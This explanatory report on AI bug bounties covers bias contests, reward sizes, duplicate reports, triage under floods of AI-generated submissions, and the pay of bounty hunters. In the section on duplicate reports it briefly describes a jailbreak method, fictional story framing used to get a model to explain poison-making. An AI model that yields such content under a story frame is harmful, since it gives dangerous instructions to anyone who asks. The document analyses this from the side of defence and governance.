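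The method also depends on correct labels. Census records show whether someone has a job, so a prediction can be right or wrong. No such record exists for the right way to crop a photo or tell a story about a nurse. Labels can also carry the bias that a bounty is supposed to find. Kucenko and colleagues cite a Rotterdam welfare fraud algorithm that learned from biased data and singled out young single mothers with limited Dutch for investigation. A hunter's model could pass a test on similar data by reproducing the same bias. Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot correct a dataset that represents a group badly or lacks the information needed to predict that group's outcomes. However, if the model's error on a group stays high after many people have tried to reduce it, that suggests the developer needs better data.

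Finally, everyone must agree on how to measure error. The method gives each group the most accurate predictions that hunters can find, but doesn't try to make error rates equal across groups. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates could still object to the final model. The framework therefore suits systems that predict a recorded outcome, such as loan repayment, but is a poor fit for most complaints about chatbots.

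### What the rewards buy

The largest rewards for bias are much smaller than those for jailbreaks or security flaws, but the amounts pay for different things.

| Programme | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bias contest, 2021 | $7,000 | Five awards, up to $3,500 each |
| Bias Buccaneers contest, 2022 | $16,000 | Four awards, up to $6,000 each |
| US Department of Defense bias contest, 2024 | $24,000 | All awards, up to $9,000 each |
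| OpenAI biology bounty, 2026 | $50,000 | One universal jailbreak |
| OpenAI security bounty, 2026 | Up to $100,000 | One exceptional critical flaw, before bonuses |

The bias figures are for whole contests, while the OpenAI figures are for single findings. The contests also asked for different things. The Department of Defense paid for examples of bias in a chatbot, and the winner found discrimination against pregnant women. Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit, asked entrants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, age and perceived gender. The $100,000 security reward is exceptional. OpenAI's usual maximum for a critical flaw in a core product is $30,000 before bonuses, according to Pogorelec.

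Twitter ran both kinds of programme in the same year, which allows a closer comparison. The Verge reported that Twitter offered $7,700 for a flaw that let an attacker take over someone's account, more than twice its top bias prize. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that campaigns for responsible algorithms, blamed the gap on weak incentives. A company can lose money or face regulators after a security breach, but the people a biased algorithm harms are often not the company's paying customers. His explanation is plausible, though Twitter also had less to gain from reports about a tool it had largely retired.

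Piao and colleagues found public prices for AI flaws in 33 bounties, and only four paid less for AI flaws than for conventional ones. Twenty used the same prices for both, and nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity. No company offered more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one. These prices apply only to AI flaws that companies have already agreed to accept, so they provide little evidence about bias.

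Few companies have offered to pay for reports of bias in their own products. Kucenko and colleagues searched for bias bounty programmes in late 2024, found five, and concluded that only Twitter had held one on its own AI tool. That may be a slight undercount, because a company can include bias in an ordinary bug bounty without announcing a contest. Piao and colleagues found, for example, that the travel company Skyscanner gave hunters an example query for "AI Bias Testing".

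### Who answers for the harm

Critics argue that a bounty lets a developer hand outsiders the work of finding harm while keeping control of the result. The developer decides what people may test, what a finding is worth and often whether the public will hear about it. Kayser-Bril pointed out that Twitter opened up its cropping algorithm but not the more influential ones that select posts and advertisements. Twitter also said it would close any report of algorithmic bias sent outside the contest as "not applicable".

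The Algorithmic Justice League describes many bounties as outsourcing in which pay is uncertain, incomplete or absent. It also warns that bounty platforms depend on companies for their income and tend to favour those companies when deciding whether to publish a report. Twitter and Bias Buccaneers, however, let entrants publish their findings after a set time, while OpenAI binds participants in its biology bounty to secrecy.

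Piao and colleagues examined about 320 public incidents involving companies in their survey. Content harms made up 41% of the incidents (26% discrimination and toxic content, 15% misinformation), but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such harms.

The two percentages measure different things, so they do not show that companies ignore 36% of incidents. The incident database relies heavily on press coverage, which may favour misinformation over security breaches that companies fix quietly. The 5% figure gives a small start-up the same weight as Google. A company may also deal with content harms outside its bounty, and eight companies gave people a separate, unpaid way to report AI problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track all these harms, though they do not argue that bounties should cover all of them. Still, most companies do not pay people to report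 a kind of problem that the public often complains about.

Supporters reply that bounties supplement a developer's own work. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) write in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* that bounties "do not shift the burden from AI developers", and also call for more testing before release. Twitter's case fits this description, since the company studied its algorithm and reduced its use before inviting outsiders to examine it. But Avin and colleagues are describing how developers ought to behave. Checking whether developers do so would require figures on companies' spending on their own testing before and after they open a bounty, and neither side offers any.

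A developer also needs staff who can act on the reports, a capacity the Algorithmic Justice League compares to a digestive system. Without such staff, a company can collect evidence of harm and leave the product unchanged. In Dennler's (2023) summary of the Queer in AI workshop, participants worried that companies might run bounties only to appear to be solving a problem, and noted that nothing guarantees a fix.

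Companies that address AI in their policies appear to make firmer commitments to hunters. Piao and colleagues found that 65% of policies that mentioned AI included commitments on response times, compared with 31% of those that didn't. For safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith, the figures were 67% and 18%. Safe harbour is valuable to outsiders who want to examine a powerful company's product, even if they never earn a reward.

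Mentioning AI probably did not cause these differences. Large companies with experienced security teams are more likely both to mention AI and to write detailed policies, and the comparison group included companies that offered little more than an email address. The figures also cover only what companies promised, so they do not show how quickly companies replied. A company can answer every report on time and still rule a harm out of scope.

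Public disclosure would make such decisions easier to challenge. The Algorithmic Justice League's researchers recommend guaranteeing some form of it, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). A developer could publish the findings of most bias reports after removing personal details. A working jailbreak has to stay secret, but the developer could still disclose how many valid reports it received, how long it took to respond and whether its new safeguards stopped the attack.

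## Duplicate reports, triage and unpaid work

Paying only the first finder saves a company money and discourages hunters from holding a flaw back, but it also means many people do useful work for free.

### The cost of coming second

Paying only the first finder of a flaw avoids two kinds of fraud. If every finder were paid in full, a hunter could pass the flaw to friends who would each claim the reward. If all the finders split one reward, a hunter could send copies under several names to get a larger share.

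Suppose a company offers $10,000 for one flaw, and each hunter who looks for it has an independent 30% chance of finding it. If every finder is equally likely to be first, each of n hunters can expect to earn, in dollars,

10,000 · (1 − 0.7ⁿ) / n

The part in brackets is the chance that at least one hunter succeeds. The table assumes that searching costs each hunter $500 in time and tools.

| Hunters | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Expected pay each | Total cost of searching | Expected duplicates |
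|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $3,000 | $500 | 0 |
| 10 | 97% | $972 | $5,000 | 2 |
| 30 | almost 100% | $333 | $15,000 | 8 |

Thirty hunters together spend $15,000 worth of effort competing for a $10,000 prize, so each loses $167 on average. The last twenty account for $10,000 of that effort but raise the chance of success by only three percentage points, which adds about $280 to the company's expected reward payments.

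If hunters knew how many rivals they had, they would stop joining at 19, when expected pay is still just above $500. In practice they have to guess, and 11 of the 24 hunters interviewed for *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023) used a programme's age as a rough guide to how crowded it was. Age is a reasonable guide. Across the 35 programmes in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, rewarded discoveries per week fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so a programme ten times as old produces about 40% as many.

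In a larger survey by Akgul and colleagues, with 159 responses, hunters rated duplicates among the five worst of 16 challenges. Some interviewees blamed companies for leaving known flaws unpatched, which gives more people time to find them. Four said it helped when a company added them to the original report, even without pay, because it reassured them that the company wasn't lying about the duplicate. But credit is a weak substitute for money, since survey participants ranked reputation ninth out of ten benefits of bug hunting.

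AI tools could make crowding much worse. If a tool cut the cost of searching in the example from $500 to $5, the prize could attract about 2,000 hunters before their expected pay fell to their costs. About 600 of them would find the flaw, so triage staff would receive one report to pay for and 599 valid duplicates. A smaller influx of hunters during the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar effect. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* cites an earlier study that found valid duplicates rose disproportionately and reduced hunters' expected reward.

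### When two prompts exploit one weakness

In ordinary software, engineers can often tell whether two reports describe the same flaw by checking whether one patch stops both attacks. With a language model, two prompts may share no words and still exploit the same weakness.

A model might refuse to explain how to make a poison but do so inside a story. One hunter might set the story in a hospital and another in a medieval court, and within a week the developer could have 40 such prompts. Paying $500 per prompt would cost the developer $20,000 and encourage hunters to write more stories instead of looking for new weaknesses. If it paid $500 per weakness instead, it would pay one hunter and leave the other 39 reports unpaid.

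The developer could borrow the software test and ask whether one mitigation stops all 40 prompts. But a broad filter might block every story about poison, along with attacks that exploit different weaknesses, and so make them all "duplicates". A narrow filter might stop only the hospital story. The hunters' pay would then depend on how the developer chose to repair the model, which they can't predict when they send their reports.

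Prizes for the first universal jailbreak avoid much of this problem, because the developer only has to judge whether one jailbreak works on every question on the list. For other jailbreaks, a developer could publish examples of jailbreaks it counts as the same weakness, and pay a smaller reward for a variant that still works after the first mitigation. The developer learns from such a variant that the mitigation was too narrow.

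### What repeated reports reveal

A duplicate report can be useful even when it describes exactly the same flaw, because an attacker is more likely to find a flaw that several people have found independently. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, used this idea to estimate how hard it is to find security flaws in the web browsers Firefox and Chromium (the open-source project behind Google Chrome). They counted a duplicate as a rediscovery only if it came from a different person. Duplicates made up 3,905 of 25,358 valid Chromium reports (15%) and 1,262 of 6,066 Firefox reports (21%).

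A higher rediscovery rate does not necessarily mean that flaws are easier to find, because the rate also depends on how many people search and for how long. Different hunters found 8.6% of flaws in Chromium's stable releases, which most people use, at least twice, compared with 4.3% in development releases, which mainly testers use. But 1,297 outsiders reported flaws in stable releases, compared with 198 for development releases, and flaws in stable releases stayed unpatched for an average of 81 days instead of 12. The rate was only twice as high even though many more people searched for much longer, so Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws in stable releases are harder to find, presumably because testers remove many of the easy ones earlier.

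Rediscoveries were also most common in the first few days after a report, then became less common. This suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, while others may stay hidden for years. A company could use this pattern to decide what to fix first, since a flaw that three people report in a week probably needs fixing sooner than an equally severe one that a single expert found after months of work.

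The study covers only conventional security flaws, but an AI developer could count rediscoveries of jailbreaks in the same way. The developer would have to check that the finders worked independently, because people often post jailbreaks on social media and 20 reports may all come from readers of one post. Such reports would still show that the jailbreak is circulating, but they would be weak evidence of how hard it was to discover.

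For bias, repeated reports can also show how widespread a problem is. One rejected applicant can't show that a hiring tool disadvantages older people, but 200 applicants with similar records might. The first-finder rule would pay only one of them, even though the evidence depends on them all. Public tests can be just as useful and go unpaid, as when Twitter users examined its cropping tool before the company held a contest. A developer could instead pay a small fixed sum for each documented case, up to a limit, though it would have to guard against invented ones. It would also need to know how many people used the tool, because 200 complaints among 1,000 users suggest a more widespread problem than 200 among 10 million.

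### One flaw, several developers

Some attacks work on models from several companies, and the finder must report the flaw to each one because developers do not normally pass reports to competitors. *FLARE-AI* surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents and found forms with between seven and 53 fields. Eight of the 12 coordinated with other organisations, and only three allowed anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know that some of the reporting channels existed.

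The team built an open-source form for sending one report to several places. Its first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, the form directs the person to the appropriate authorities, because possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise it shows only relevant questions, six of them compulsory, and produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The person can download the report or choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. The system does not store reports by default, which reduces the risk of an attacker stealing a collection of unpatched flaws.

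The team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and watched security researchers use prototypes to report real flaws. It has not yet measured whether the form increases reporting or speeds up repairs.

A shared form also leaves payment unsettled. A hunter who reports one jailbreak to three developers might earn three rewards or none, depending on each company's scope and whether someone had already reported it. Confidentiality terms can also prevent sharing. The non-disclosure agreement for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology bounty, for example, appears to bar participants from warning another company whose model has the same weakness. Developers could set up a joint fund that paid once for a shared flaw, but they would first have to agree on how much to pay and when each could see the report.

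### Too many reports to check

Triage becomes expensive when a report takes seconds to generate and an hour to check. If an engineer's hour costs $100 and one report in 50 is valid, a company spends $5,000 on triage per valid report, before paying any reward.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data over the internet, ended their bug bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*. Google paused product reports in its open-source programme on 1 October for the same reason, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Keverenge reported that Google had warned in March of a surge in reports that included hallucinated bugs. The pause affects projects such as Go, a programming language, and Angular, a toolkit for building websites. Google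 promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

AI can also find real flaws, and Google's own AI agents have uncovered bugs that people had missed for years. But a hunter can submit a model's output without checking it, leaving that work to the company. Google now directs people to its other bounties or to a separate scheme that pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Engineers must still review each proposed improvement, but a good one gives them a fix as well as a description of the problem.

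Bounty platforms and individual programmes have responded with stricter rules. Bugcrowd reported that its queue had grown by 334% in three weeks, and in March 2026 it announced permanent bans for people who submit low-effort reports in bulk. GitHub now requires a working demonstration. Immunefi limits new hunters to one report a day until they have earned a reward. Cantina takes a deposit and keeps it if the report is spam.

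These rules can also stop good reports. The security firm GitGuardian found private keys, which work like passwords, that companies had accidentally exposed. Triage staff closed its reports without a reward because it had not proved the keys could be exploited, which would have required an actual attack.

A developer can automate some of the checking of jailbreak reports, as Anthropic did with its grader. Checking bias reports is harder to automate because someone must judge whether the unequal treatment is harmful and whether the hunter's examples are representative.

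### Rules that deter hunters but not attackers

Deposits and compulsory demonstrations make reporting harder for honest hunters but don't affect attackers, who don't submit reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) examines this imbalance with a mathematical model that extends the one by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang.

In the model, hunters and attackers race to find the same severe flaws. Hunters join until their expected payoff only just covers the burden of taking part, so a stricter rule drives some of them away. With simplified notation, the company's cost is

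C = K · (A · D + H · b) + β · S

Here K is the chance that a severe flaw remains when the software is released. A is the chance that attackers reach it first, H is the chance that hunters do, D is the damage from an attack and b is the bounty. S is the hunters' total search effort, which in the model is proportional to the number of reports, and β is the triage burden per unit of that effort. A stricter rule lowers S, which saves triage work, but also raises A because attackers face fewer rivals.

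Oyama and colleagues calculated the effect of a rule that cut the number of expert hunters from about 26 to 9, with the bounty unchanged. The costs are in their model's own units, not dollars.

| Triage burden (β) | Cost before the rule | Cost after the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.10 | 14.28 | +1.18 |
| 0.2 | 14.95 | 15.01 | +0.06 |
| 0.4 | 16.80 | 15.75 | −1.05 |
| 0.8 | 20.50 | 17.22 | −3.28 |

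The rule hurts the company if β is below about 0.21 and helps it if β is higher. This threshold rises with the cost of a breach. A bank with an efficient triage team might therefore lose from a rule that helps a small volunteer project. Under the main assumptions, a company that can freely adjust its bounty never gains from the rule, since it could discourage reports just as well by offering less.

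The damage can be hard for a platform to see. In the model, the remaining hunters have fewer rivals, so each searches harder and wins more often. Their average earnings and success rates rise even as attackers find more of the flaws.

No company can look up its own β, but the paper offers a simpler check. The rule has certainly helped if

savings on triage and bounties > D × fall in valid severe reports

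because attackers can gain at most one flaw for each report the company loses. Suppose a rule saves $300,000 a year and valid severe reports fall from 12 to 10. If each breach would cost $100,000, the extra damage is at most $200,000, so the rule has paid for itself. If each would cost $1 million, the check gives no answer, since attackers may not have found either flaw.

The model's main weakness is that it contains no worthless reports. Every report costs the same to process and comes from genuine searching, so the model leaves out the biggest benefit of an anti-spam rule. It may also exaggerate the danger from attackers, who do not always look for the same flaws as bounty hunters. Atefi and colleagues found that exploited browser flaws differed in severity and affected releases from those that outsiders reported, although they could identify only 55 exploited flaws. The threshold is therefore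 more useful as a way to think about the trade-off than as a number to apply.

AI changes the trade-off further. In the model, a flaw disappears once a hunter reports it, whereas a jailbreak report may lead only to a partial mitigation. Losing one jailbreak hunter may therefore matter less than losing a security hunter, because the report would not have stopped attackers completely. With bias, there may be no attacker looking for the same flaw, but the harm continues unnoticed if people are deterred from reporting it. A deposit is most likely to deter people with little money.

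### Insecure work

The unpaid searching in the $10,000 example is central to the labour critique of bug bounties. *Bounty Everything*, a 2022 report by Ellis and Stevens that draws on interviews with hackers, describes bounty hunting as piecework. Companies pay for each bug on terms that vary widely, and hunters get neither the job security nor the access that in-house security staff have. Ellis and Stevens also argue that a badly designed bounty can make software worse. If cheap outside labour is always available to catch mistakes, a company can keep releasing unfinished products and fixing them later, a practice they call "perpetual beta".

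The evidence on income supports the first part of this argument. An average hunter earned around $250 for a flaw, according to Popular Science's *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money* (2022). Of the 115 people who gave their yearly bounty income in the survey by Akgul and colleagues, 90 earned less than about $30,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more. Most worked on bounties for less than 20 hours a week, so these figures do not show what a full-time hunter would make. Still, several interviewees kept another job for stability, and five said the uncertainty stopped them from hunting full time. One described going weeks without finding a bug as "kind of depressing".

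The same survey shows why people do it anyway. Participants rated money and learning as the two main benefits, and 14 of the 24 interviewees mentioned flexible hours. About 40% of the survey participants lived in South Asia, where $250 buys more than it does in California, and about a third had no education beyond high school. Many of them might struggle to get a security job at an American company. But the survey probably makes bounties look somewhat better than they are, because it couldn't reach people who had tried and given up. Two interviewees also said the low barrier to entry was deceptive, since they had needed years to build their skills.

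The claim about perpetual beta is harder to assess, because the figures on pay can't show whether having a bounty makes companies test less. But a bounty clearly creates work inside the company as well as outside it. *The platformization of cybersecurity* (Plantin and Hurel, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 people who managed bounties at 10 organisations. These managers had to attract good hunters, deal with poor reports, find the colleague responsible for each flaw and negotiate when hunters could publish. Some colleagues denied that a flaw was serious or said it was someone else's responsibility. One manager compared reporting a flaw to telling the product's owner that "they have an ugly baby", and described high rates of burnout.

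Most of the managers nonetheless liked the work, especially dealing directly with hunters. Their satisfaction doesn't refute the labour critique, because managers draw a salary whether or not anyone finds a bug. Plantin and Hurel also recruited some of them through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, which probably skewed the sample towards satisfied customers. All this evidence on hunters and managers comes from security bounties, and people who test models for bias or dangerous biology may have different skills, incomes and motives.

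### Paying for effort

Katie Moussouris, who started Microsoft's first bounty, thinks companies should spend more on permanent staff. She told Popular Science that ever-larger rewards for one-off finds would eventually make it hard for companies to hire the best people. But staff can't fully replace outside researchers. In both browsers that Atefi and colleagues studied, outsiders reported significantly different types of flaws than internal teams did.

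Other arrangements keep outsiders involved and reduce their risk. A company can contract a specialist for a fixed number of days, or keep one on retainer to test new systems. It can also reward effort within an ordinary bounty. One manager interviewed by Plantin and Hurel sometimes pays a bonus for a detailed report even if it is a duplicate. Seven of the 24 hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said pay should reflect effort as well as results.

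Such a change need not cost much. With ten hunters and a $10,000 prize, each hunter has about a 10% chance of winning and a 90% chance of losing the $500 spent on searching. Suppose the company instead paid each hunter $500 and cut the prize to $5,000. Each hunter's expected pay would rise from $972 to $986, and nobody would lose money. The company's expected bill would rise by about $140. However, the company would owe $5,000 in fees even if nobody found anything. It would also have to limit the number of places, or people would sign up for the fee and do no work.

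AI developers are well placed to try this. Anthropic and OpenAI already select the participants in their private bounties, so they can limit how many fees they pay. Hunters usually test a model on the developer's servers, where the developer can see how much they have tried, whereas someone searching downloaded software leaves no such record. Failed attempts also help a developer judge how well its safeguards hold up, but a bounty that pays only for success gives hunters nothing for them. Fees should depend on the time spent and the quality of the work rather than the number of prompts, which a hunter could easily inflate with an automated tool.

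Paying for time may suit bias testing even better. Someone who spends a day checking how a chatbot treats people like them provides evidence even if they find the same problem as the previous tester, or no problem. But fixed fees can disadvantage outsiders, because the developer must choose whom to pay before it sees any results. It may overlook an unknown hunter with no degree or professional contacts, who could have entered an open bounty without needing approval.
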